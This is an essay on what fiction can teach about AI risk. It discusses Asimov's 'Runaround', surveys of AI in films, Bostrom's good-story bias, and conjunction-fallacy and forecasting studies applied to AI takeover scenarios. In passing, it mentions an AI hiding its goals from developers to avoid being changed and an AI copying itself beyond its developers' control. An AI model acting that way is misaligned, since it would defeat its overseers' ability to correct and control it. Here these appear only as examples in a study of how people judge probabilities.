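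Hazlett's example from fiction is a scene in the film *Brokeback Mountain* (2005). Ennis hears that his lover Jack was killed by an exploding tyre, and immediately pictures a gang murdering Jack. Viewers alieve that Ennis is terrified of anti-gay violence. Hazlett argues that they thereby alieve that the threat of such violence terrorized real gay people in twentieth-century America. This alief is true, and Hazlett assumes that the filmmakers would not easily have got it wrong and that sensible viewers would have resisted the scene if it had been unrealistic. He therefore counts the alief as knowledge. In *Imagination that amounts to knowledge from fiction*, Hazlett (2017) argued more generally that imagining can be part of knowing something as well as a cause of it.

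The argument works if one accepts these assumptions and Hazlett's view that a true and reliable representation is enough for knowledge. The assumptions are reasonable for *Brokeback Mountain*, since the violence was real and the filmmakers could find out about it. But viewers cannot tell from the scene whether its makers were reliable, because ill-informed filmmakers could have made an equally moving one. Someone who learned about the violence this way could give a doubter no reason to believe it except that the film had felt true. There is not yet any reason to make these assumptions about a film on superintelligence.

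### Fiction compared with thought experiments

Cognitivists often argue that fiction works in the same way as the thought experiments that philosophers and scientists use. Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, described thought experiments as scientific fictions and literary fictions as aesthetic thought experiments. She held that experiments and works of art both draw attention to some of their own features, as a Jackson Pollock painting does with the viscosity of paint. But the painting is made of paint, while a novel about a jealous man only describes one, so readers will learn about jealousy from it only if the description is accurate.

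Currie thinks the comparison breaks down, mainly because literary fiction has a style and a complex narrative. In a standard thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Readers have little to respond to except the numbers and the act. Readers of a novel also respond to the prose, the narrator and everything that has happened to the characters, and they may not know which of these influenced their verdict. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* similarly argues that fictions include variables an experimenter has to keep out, and should therefore bias readers more than thought experiments do.

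De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, defended the extra detail that fiction has compared with short philosophical cases. They pointed out that short cases do not protect people from bias. In one experiment, professional philosophers were more likely to judge several versions of the trolley problem morally equivalent if they first read about dropping or pushing somebody into the trolley's path than if they first read about a switch. De Smedt and De Cruz also thought that short cases leave out emotions people may need to appreciate what a decision involves. They preferred an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which an enemy finds a fleet of human survivors every 33 minutes, however often it escapes. The leaders suspect that a passenger ship is giving away the fleet's position, so they destroy it with its 1,345 passengers. The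 pursuit ends, and 47,973 people survive.

This may well give viewers a better idea of what it would be like to make such a decision, but it is a poor test of whether the decision was right, because the writers chose to have the pursuit end. According to De Smedt and De Cruz, the original script had the pilots see people inside the ship. Under pressure from the television network, the makers cut this and later showed some ambiguous movement behind the portholes. Viewers' moral judgments may depend heavily on whether they think anybody was on board, and the network's preferences affected how clearly they could see this, which is the kind of interference that worried Currie.

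De Smedt and De Cruz made the more promising suggestion of comparing a bare case with a detailed version of it to see what difference the details make. That would be a proper experiment, but it requires two versions that differ only in the details, and novelists rarely write both.

A story can still show that something is possible. *Fact, Fiction and Fantasy* argues that fiction alone can provide only knowledge of what is possible, necessary or probable given certain conditions. Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* can teach a reader that an anarchist utopia is possible, but not that one exists. A reader can learn about Victorian sexism from Edwin Abbott's *Flatland*, but only by treating the novel as a historical document. George Orwell's *Animal Farm* can teach a reader that revolutions of a certain type end in dictatorship, but the reader must already know that Russia's revolution was of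 that type to conclude anything about Russia.

This division seems right to me, except that imagining something is not always a good test of whether it is possible. De Smedt and De Cruz wrote that Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* shows in detail how an anarchist society could function. Heinlein's moon has no laws, and the friends of a murdered man kill the murderer. Critics of anarchism would doubt that there would be few such killings, but Heinlein settled this by having a character say so. Claims of necessity are even harder to support. Readers may be unable to imagine *Animal Farm* ending with a wise and kindly pig in charge, but Lucretius could not imagine a finite space without an edge, and such a space is possible.

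Vidmar's *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* challenges the view, sometimes held by sceptics, that literature can at best provide hypotheses. The sceptics are right about most claims but too strict about claims of possibility. If a story contains a case that readers can work through for themselves, the story can settle whether such a case is coherent.

### Asimov's conflicting rules

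Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) contains a case of this kind. His robots must follow three laws. First, they must not harm people or let people come to harm by doing nothing. Second, they must obey people's orders unless this conflicts with the first law. Third, they must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the first two. The laws look sound, and their ranking seems to resolve any conflict between them.

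Two men on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the Sun. One of them casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a distant pool. The pool turns out to be dangerous to robots, and because Speedy was expensive, his makers had strengthened the law that tells him to protect himself. He approaches until his drive to protect himself balances his drive to obey, and then circles the pool without reaching it or coming back. Eventually one of the men walks out into the deadly heat, and the first law makes Speedy rescue him.

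Some invented numbers illustrate how the rules produce this. Suppose the order pushes Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 6, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 10 at the pool, falling by 1 for each kilometre of distance. At 4 kilometres the two balance, so he gets no closer. The failure depends on both the casual order and the expensive robot. An urgent order with a strength of 12 would have sent him all the way. So would the casual order if he had been an ordinary robot with half as much concern for himself, because the danger would then push back with a strength of at most 5.

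The story therefore supports the conclusion that rules which look sound can conflict, and that a machine following them can end up doing nothing useful. This holds even though Asimov was wrong about Mercury and nobody has built a robot like Speedy, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. Their grounds for the conclusion would be just as good if the story were dull. Writing it may also have helped Asimov find the problem. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, noted that philosophers who compare fiction with thought experiments mostly discuss finished works, and argued that writing fiction can itself be a way of doing philosophy.

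As Asimov states his laws, obedience ranks strictly above self-preservation, so Speedy should have gone to the pool however casual the order was. He gets stuck only because the laws in his brain act as pushes of different strengths, so the story is about rules that a machine weighs against each other. But strict ranking has problems too. Speedy would destroy himself for even a trivial errand, and the men might still have no selenium. Ranking also cannot help when a single law conflicts with itself, for example when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

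Asimov's "Runaround" cannot show how often real systems would get stuck as its robot Speedy does. The plot needed something to go wrong, and Asimov could have written the same story whether such robots would get stuck on one errand in ten or one in ten million. The story is therefore not evidence of the rate, just as *The Terminator* is not evidence that AI is dangerous. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to give real machines many orders in realistic conditions and count how often they got stuck. Today's AI systems also learn much of their behaviour in training instead of following three built-in laws, so a rate measured on machines like Speedy might not apply to them.

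## What films and novels about AI show, and how the needs of drama select it

Asimov's robot had to get stuck, because there would have been no story if it had simply fetched the selenium. Other writers need a story too, and if that need pushes most of them in the same direction, fiction about AI as a whole will be lopsided in ways that nobody could detect from a single story. Several groups of researchers have counted or classified what this fiction contains, and their results are less one-sided than complaints about Hollywood might suggest.

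### What researchers have counted

Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, examined 134 science fiction films, along with some television series, that scored above 5 on IMDb, and found 108 different robots. They defined a robot as anything artificial that senses and acts by means of real or invented technology, which excluded E.T., an alien, and Pinocchio, who moves by magic. They classed 74 of the robots as humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at close to a human level. Of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were loyal to their owners.

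So most robot servants in popular films are faithful. But the figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers put robots that leave service during the story into a separate category, "Freedman", and it is unclear whether the 59 include them. They also listed Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), as a servant, although she leaves her owner at the end of the film.

The sample is weighted heavily towards currently popular films. About a third came from the most recent five years, and less than 6% from before 1980. Nearly all were in English. Six of the 108 entries come from the *Terminator* series, and the list also includes Iron Man, who is a human in a suit rather than an AI. The paper reports that 12% of the films have cyborgs, but 27 out of 134 is 20%. These problems don't affect the main results much, but differences of a few percentage points are not reliable.

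*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) examines 115 fictional AIs that appeared between 1912 and 2019, 93 of them from novels and only seven from films. Experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers chose the AIs. Two experts then scored each one on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness and human shape, and their scores agreed closely. Statistical grouping of similar AIs produced four types: 46 humanlike AIs, 26 "buddies" such as the spaceship computer HAL 9000, 25 that run infrastructure, and 18 simple machines. All the infrastructure AIs date from 1970 or later, once writers had computer networks to think about.

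On a friendliness scale that ran up to 1, the averages for the four types lay between 0.56 and 0.84. Infrastructure, the type that includes Skynet, averaged 0.82. These averages do not show how friendly AI in fiction usually is, because the experts chose AIs for variety and influence. When several AIs were alike, they took only the original, so fifty imitations of Skynet would count once. The sample is therefore quite good for finding how many distinct ideas writers have had, but it cannot show how common each portrayal is.

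Ideas about AI also extend beyond robot wars. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the ideas in them into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then no longer need each other. They hope that it will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them, as in *The Terminator*. This scheme depends partly on who is reading, however, and *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responded by interpreting the same hopes and fears in terms of gender.

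A count of existing stories cannot find stories that nobody has written. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked scholars from several disciplines what was missing. They reported that the dominant stories are about threats or technology as a quick fix, and leave out what AI can actually do and what it is like to live with every day. One participant called this a "story crisis". Interviews are a sensible way to look for gaps, but their results depend on what the interviewees have read or seen.

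Researchers make a further selection when they choose which stories to cite. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) found that most mentions of fictional robots in computing papers were of neutral or utopian ones. Computer scientists and cinema audiences may therefore have quite different robots in mind when they talk about science fiction.

### Bostrom's good-story bias

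In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called one possible effect of this selection on people's judgment good-story bias. If films, television and novels shape people's intuitions about which futures are realistic, he argued, people should suspect that they overrate futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He asked readers when they had last seen a film about sudden human extinction, and remarked that "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He recommended giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

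Bostrom expected this correction to move probability from exciting catastrophes to dull ones, and possibly to raise the probability of catastrophe overall. The second effect does not follow from the bias alone, because a future in which AI systems are useful and nobody loses control of them is also dull, and the correction makes it more probable too.

He called the research on risk perception messy, and warned that even firm evidence about how people misjudge personal risks might not apply to human extinction. Finding out whether films change people's beliefs takes experiments. It is easier to establish that writers and studios prefer some futures to others, and one can work out what each preference leaves out.

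### What the conventions leave out

Drama needs conflict, so laws that worked perfectly would have left Asimov with little to write about. Kanta Dihal, one of the researchers in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, called his laws a storytelling device and found it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report had referred to them. Viewers may conclude that AI systems always cause trouble, because nobody makes films about systems that work without incident. But the conflict doesn't have to come from the AI. R2-D2 can stay loyal throughout *Star Wars* because the war already provides the conflict. This may partly explain why Saffari and colleagues found so many faithful robots.

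When the AI is the opponent, writers tend to give it motives that an audience will recognize. Saffari and colleagues noted that once film robots become intelligent enough, they usually want to survive and begin to feel fear as a result. *Fiction meets fact* compared recent films and series with real engineering and also found that they often portray AI with humanlike emotions and intentions. The paperclip maximizer has no grievance against anyone, so it gives an actor no villain to play. A viewer who knows only the film villains may expect a dangerous system to be hostile, and may trust one that is polite and eager to help.

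A writer may have to give machines an implausible motive to keep people in the story. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, which Eden called a highly unlikely purpose. If the machines had no use for human beings, there would be nobody left for the film to be about.

Films also need something visible to show, so they tend to give AI a physical form. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Fantasies, power and humanity*, films of the 1960s and 1970s mostly represented AI as supercomputers with distorted voices and blinking lights, and cyborgs replaced them in the 1980s. About 69% of the robots in Saffari and colleagues' sample are humanoid, whereas 40% of the AIs that Osawa and colleagues studied belong to the humanlike type. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap is in the expected direction. A novelist can describe a mind spread across a telephone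 network, as Shin'ichi Hoshi did in *Voice Net*, as easily as a man made of metal. Films leave the impression that a dangerous AI is an object in a particular place that somebody could shoot or unplug, which is not true of a program running on thousands of computers at once.

The heroes also need a chance of winning. If the machine is far more capable than they are, the writer has to handicap it, for example by sending one assassin when it could have sent a hundred. Audiences see people survive several attacks, learn from them and win through courage, which makes AI look less dangerous than it might be, while the demand for conflict makes it look more dangerous. Somebody who knows only that Hollywood distorts AI therefore cannot tell whether to worry more or less.

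Most films last about two hours and follow the same few people throughout. Bostrom's sudden extinction would be over in a minute, so it does not fit that form, and neither do very slow changes. In the same 2002 paper, he imagined a future in which minds that can copy themselves compete for resources. Those that spend time on play and other unproductive activities gradually lose ground to those that do not, until the things that people value have disappeared. Nobody attacks anybody, and no single day matters more than another. People who have learned about AI from films may expect a moment when something important is obviously happening and there is still time to respond, but there might not be one.

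Films usually have a clear ending as well. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, by a writer who had written a book of hypothetical scenarios, explains that speculative writers start from an apocalyptic ending, work backwards, and write only the steps that lead to it. This can make the ending seem inevitable, because the story omits the points where events could have gone another way. A clear ending can also suggest that destroying one machine ends the danger, although people could build another.

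### An example with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect of selection can be. Suppose there are only three possible futures: AI causes a sudden, silent disaster, AI is harmless, or people fight a long war with robots. Suppose also that writers come up with 100,000 film ideas in exact proportion to how probable these futures are, although real writers' ideas match the probabilities much less closely.

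| Future | Probability | Chance that an idea becomes a film | Ideas | Films | Share of films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, sudden disaster | 60% | 0.1% | 60,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Harmless AI | 35% | 1% | 35,000 | 350 | 25% |
| Long war with robots | 5% | 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 71% |

Robot wars account for 71% of the films, although the probability of such a war is only 5%. The most probable future accounts for 4% of the films. A viewer who relied on the films would put the probability of some kind of disaster at about 75%, fairly close to the correct 65%. But this viewer would prepare for a robot war, perhaps by demanding a bigger army, although other disasters are much more likely.

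A viewer who knows the chances in the third column can easily correct for the selection. Dividing the number of films of each kind by the chance that such an idea becomes a film gives 60,000, 35,000 and 5,000, which are the original proportions. The ratios between the chances would be enough to recover these proportions, but mistakes about them can greatly change the result. If the viewer believed that 0.5% of ideas about silent disasters became films, instead of 0.1%, the 60 films would imply only 12,000 such ideas, and the estimated probability of a silent disaster would be 23% instead of 60%.

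For some subjects, such as murder, viewers can check how selective television stories are by comparing them with police records. There are no records of how superintelligence turned out. Counting more films does not help, because the count leaves out the ideas that writers and studios turned down. Even an archive of rejected scripts would miss the ideas that writers never developed because they knew nobody would buy them.

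The example also depends on the ideas arriving in the right proportions. If writers take most of their ideas from older films, someone who knew every number in the third column could work out what writers have been thinking about, but not what will happen.

Good-story bias is therefore a reason to distrust an impression that comes from films, but it does not provide a better estimate. It applies only as far as films have influenced someone's opinion, so an estimate that rests on other grounds needs no correction for it.

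### Stories that break the conventions

Bostrom's question about films of sudden extinction invites counterexamples, and many older stories describe the end of humanity. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) lists several. In Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805), the human population dwindles through infertility. Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) describes a lifeless Earth. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague is the main cause of humanity's end.

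These works show that writers can make extinction interesting, but not that they can do so when it is sudden and leaves nobody behind. De Grainville's people die out gradually, and Shelley keeps one man, Lionel, alive to watch everyone else die and come to terms with it. H. G. Wells complained in 1897 that if a writer put human extinction in a tale, every reviewer in London would call the theme utterly impossible. Bostrom makes a similar point, but Wells made it more than a century earlier and as a writer of fiction.

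E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) breaks more of the conventions. People live alone in underground rooms, where a vast Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. The Machine has no face and no plans, and the story has no villain or battle. When the Machine begins to fail, people complain about the faults in the music and then get used to them. By the time the air goes bad, nobody understands the whole Machine well enough to repair it, and the man who sees what is coming cannot prevent it. Forster was writing a short story and had no film budget to recover, but he still included a quarrel between this man and his mother, a definite ending in which the Machine stops and both of them die, and some hope in the people who survive on the surface.

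In *Her*, Theodore, a lonely man who writes personal letters for other people, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system who is only a voice. He learns that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them, and eventually she and the other operating systems leave. The film has no war like the one in *The Terminator*, but Samantha has recognizably human feelings, and the plot is a love affair that ends. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a review of academic research, mentions her and Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, as machines that embody male fantasies of the ideal woman and then seek independence by leaving or killing the man. A film without a killer robot can still use the familiar plot in which the machine wants to be free.

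Conventions like these make some futures rare in fiction but don't exclude them, so the example gave silent disasters a small but nonzero chance of becoming films. Forster invented the Machine in "The Machine Stops" as freely as Cameron invented Skynet in *The Terminator*, so his story isn't stronger evidence just because it avoids Hollywood's habits. It can only suggest a hypothesis that the usual films leave out, which is that people who depend on an automatic system may lose the ability to manage without it and not notice. Researchers can check this by testing people who have relied on such systems for years.

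## Experiments on how added detail changes judged probability

Writers and studios influence which futures people hear about, but the way a future is described can also lead readers to overestimate its probability. Psychologists have found that adding a detail to the description of an event can make people think it more probable, although by the conjunction rule an added detail can never make an event more probable. Most of their experiments used a sentence or two about floods, patients or diplomats, and none of those described below used a story about AI.

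### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. This mistake, judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts, is called the conjunction fallacy.

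Tversky and Kahneman thought people had answered the easier question of how much Linda resembles each kind of person. When they asked 88 other students that question, 85% ranked her as most like a feminist, less like a feminist bank teller, and least like a bank teller. When they removed the description and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. Detail therefore raises judged probability only when it suits what people already think of the character, and a detail that clashes lowers it. For example, people rightly thought it less probable that a man called Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby than that either is true alone.

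A motive can have the same effect as a fitting detail. In another problem, students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with an old conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by probability. For 86 students, one possibility was that he had killed one of his employees. For another 85, it was that he had killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police. The second version is less probable because it excludes killings for any other reason. Yet 50% of those who read it ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who read the first version. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to raise judged probability if the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely, and would not have occurred to people on their own.

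Takeover scenarios often contain motives of this type. For example, an AI system may hide its goals so that its developers will not change them. A reader who had never thought of this reason may find the deception more probable with it than without it.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether the fallacy affects predictions of real events. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen in 1983. In July they asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Some participants judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause.

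| Outcome in 1983 | Judged probability alone | Added cause | Judged probability with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| A complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| A 30% drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

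These figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average. The students judged the flood. The forecasters judged the break in relations, and thought it more than three times as probable when it came with an invasion. People chose from nine options, running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, so the exact size of the gap may depend on the options. But for all three outcomes, people wrongly judged the more detailed version to be more probable.

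Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance of an invasion and a 30% chance that an invasion would end diplomatic relations. The probability of both is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. But the 30% comes to mind first and raises the forecaster's estimate.

Each forecaster in this experiment judged only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought this design was more realistic, because people outside a laboratory rarely see a story next to a bare statement of its ending. Readers of an AI takeover scenario usually don't see the two together either.

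The experiment doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong, because either raising the estimate for the break alone or lowering the estimate for the invasion and the break together would satisfy the conjunction rule. Forecasters who read only about a break in relations may not have thought of Poland, so their estimate of 0.14% may have been too low. The sentence about Poland could therefore have both misled people about how probable the whole story was and reminded them of a real way relations might end.

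Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability, but that relying on them as the main way of estimating probabilities could be highly misleading. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they were concerned that scenarios favour outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. A careful plan can also fail in many ways that are each unlikely but together may be as probable as success, and a single story can't easily cover them all.

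Added detail could make either side in the debate over AI overconfident. A writer can describe an AI system that carries out a clever plan to take control, or engineers who carry out a clever plan to stop it. Either story may leave out the many dull ways in which plans go wrong.

### Whether the wording is to blame

According to Keren and Teigen's *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach* (2004), Tversky and Kahneman's research prompted hundreds of articles testing how robust its findings were. One objection is that people misunderstand the question. When asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, people may assume that "bank teller" means one who is not a feminist, in which case choosing the second is not a mistake.

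Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out the possibility that people took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. They asked 119 people to rate the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, which gave people no reason to read one as excluding the other, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the statement said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 people still judged the feminist bank teller more probable. This is considerably fewer, so misunderstanding may explain part of the original result, but it can't easily explain all of it.

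Tversky and Kahneman also tested 103 doctors. In one case, a patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. The doctors ranked symptoms by how likely she was to have them, and most ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% made this kind of mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 doctors whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, 60 said no.

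A deeper objection is that no answer about Linda can be wrong. Some psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer, think that a probability is a frequency, such as how often a coin lands heads over many tosses. *Naive probability* (2015) explains that on this view probabilities do not apply to unique events. The questions about Linda and 1983 concern unique events, since Linda is one woman and 1983 happened only once. The objection would also apply to the probability of an AI takeover, since nobody can repeat this century and count how often a takeover happens.

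But the fallacy also occurs where frequencies clearly apply. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones that would be rolled 20 times. People chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does. Among the people who played for real money, 65% preferred the longer one, presumably because its extra green makes it look more like what the die would produce. The problem didn't include the word "probability", so a misunderstanding of that word can't explain the result.

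Gigerenzer and his allies are right that people are less likely to judge a combination more common than one of its parts when they are asked for frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In 65% of the answers, the second percentage was higher. When they asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% of students made this mistake. This fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. If people imagine a group and count its members, they can see that the smaller group is part of the larger one.

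People may also prefer the detailed answer because it tells them more. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one that it will be between 3% and 12%, though it is more likely to be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that someone who asked what Linda was up to these days could reasonably prefer to hear that she was a feminist bank teller. But they doubted that people had taken a question about probability as a request for the most informative answer, and pointed out that the mistake also occurred in bets and numerical estimates. A detailed AI scenario can be valuable because it is informative, but its usefulness is not evidence that it will come true.

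Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the two statements about Linda directly. But 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science made it when the two statements were in a list of eight. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't measure how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

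### Listing the ways something could happen

A writer can add detail without making an event more specific. "The flight will be late because of weather, a missing crew member, a fault or anything else" describes the same event as "the flight will be late", so the two are equally probable. Listing the ways an event could happen is called unpacking. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, reported that unpacking an event raises the probability people give it and that unpacking its alternatives lowers it.

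Their explanation was that people attach probabilities to descriptions rather than to events. Each description has a certain amount of support, which means how strongly the evidence for it strikes a person. The judged probability of one description compared with another is its share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose a traveller's support is 2 for "late" and 8 for "on time". The traveller will put the probability of a late flight at 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. A list of possible causes of delay then reminds the traveller of several possibilities and raises the support for "late" to 4. The probability rises to 4/(4 + 8), or 33%, although the traveller has learned nothing new about the flight. If a list of ways the flight could still arrive on time, such as a strong tailwind or a spare crew, then raises the support for "on time" to 12, the probability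 falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 25%.

The same formula explains why people's probabilities for several outcomes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose three candidates are running for mayor, and each has a support of 4 when a voter considers them individually. The other two would have a combined support of 8 if considered individually, but the voter groups them as "someone else", with a support of only 6. The voter gives each candidate a probability of 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, and the three add up to 120%. With only two candidates, the alternative to one is a specific person, and Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for two alternatives do add up to 100%.

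Unpacking an event into specific possibilities can correct an estimate as well as distort it. Someone who forgot about the weather will underestimate the chance of a late flight, and a list of causes that includes weather may correct this. Whether unpacking improves accuracy depends on whether people had neglected the event more than its alternatives. A takeover scenario usually lists the ways AI systems could gain control but leaves "nothing of the kind happens" as a single vague alternative.

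Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker for frequencies than for probabilities, which fits with the results of the health survey.

### Tetlock's scenario exercise

For almost 20 years, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgment, asked experts to predict political and economic events. Collins reports that the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, but did barely better than if they had given each of three possible outcomes the same probability. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories, predicted better than those he called "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

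Tetlock's 2005 book on this research includes an exercise in which foxes did worse. Consultants often advise companies to imagine a wide range of futures to reduce overconfidence. Tetlock tried this with his experts, who imagined ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, although the outcomes excluded one another and the total should still have been 100%.

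Tversky and Koehler's account would predict this. The experts had unpacked one outcome after another, and each seemed more probable as they considered it. Tetlock described how someone might imagine Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States, and find it increasingly hard to remember all the other possibilities.

The experts also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the total of 158%, which would have been a mistake whatever happened. Canada stayed together, so any method that made people take its break-up more seriously was bound to look bad. But sovereignty came within a percentage point of a majority in Quebec in 1995, and if a few more people had voted for it, the same exercise might have seemed to improve the experts' forecasts.

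Foxes who specialized in the topic were the most affected by the added detail. They probably knew enough to invent plausible futures and were open-minded enough to believe in them. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found something similar in experts' views of the past. Those with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way.

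When events surprised them, hedgehogs changed their minds by only about 19% of the amount the rules of probability required, according to Collins, compared with 59% for foxes. Refusing to consider odd possibilities helps when nothing unusual happens, but it also prevents people from noticing when something does, so Tetlock's result doesn't mean that people should think like hedgehogs. If the result carries over to AI, though, people who know the subject well and pride themselves on an open mind should be especially careful after writing a scenario.

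### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, including Tetlock, reported experiments from the project in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). In the first year, they randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training or probability training, or to no training. The forecasters then gave probabilities for real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could change them until each question closed.

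The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it happens, and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

Forecasters with scenario training were modestly more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were slightly more accurate still. For people who worked alone, the average score for forecasts made in a question's first week (lower is better) was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. For people who worked in teams, last-week forecasts were slightly worse with scenario training, at 0.24 compared with 0.22 for no training. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the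 probability training. In *Better forecasting*, Collins summarized a later analysis of all four years of the project, which found an improvement of around 10% for both types of training.

These results don't necessarily contradict Tetlock's exercise, because the two interventions were different. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

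Mellers and colleagues did not test imagining futures separately from the warnings, so their experiment doesn't show which part helped. It may be that only the warnings helped, or imagining futures may help people once they know how to keep their probabilities consistent. Either way, scenario methods don't have to make forecasts worse.

The tournament is only a rough guide to forecasts about AI takeover. Its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so forecasters soon found out whether they had been right. Many of the questions also had precedents, such as earlier prime ministers losing office. Probability training relies on precedents, and forecasts about superintelligence have no close precedents.

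### Reading a long AI scenario

The conjunction experiments, which Yudkowsky applied to futurists in an essay on Read the Sequences, also suggest how readers can avoid being misled by detail. A reader can write down a probability for AI takeover before reading the scenario, then afterwards write down one for takeover in general and one for the events as told. Estimating the probability of the events as told properly means going through each step, but a rough number is enough for a comparison.

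Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5%, then reads a takeover scenario and thinks there is an 8% chance that events will happen as it describes. These estimates are inconsistent, because the scenario is only one way a takeover could happen. If it showed the reader a possibility they had wrongly dismissed, such as an AI system copying itself to computers its developers do not control, then the estimate for takeover should rise to at least 8%. If the reader already knew about every step, the detail more likely made the story convincing, and the 8% should come down.

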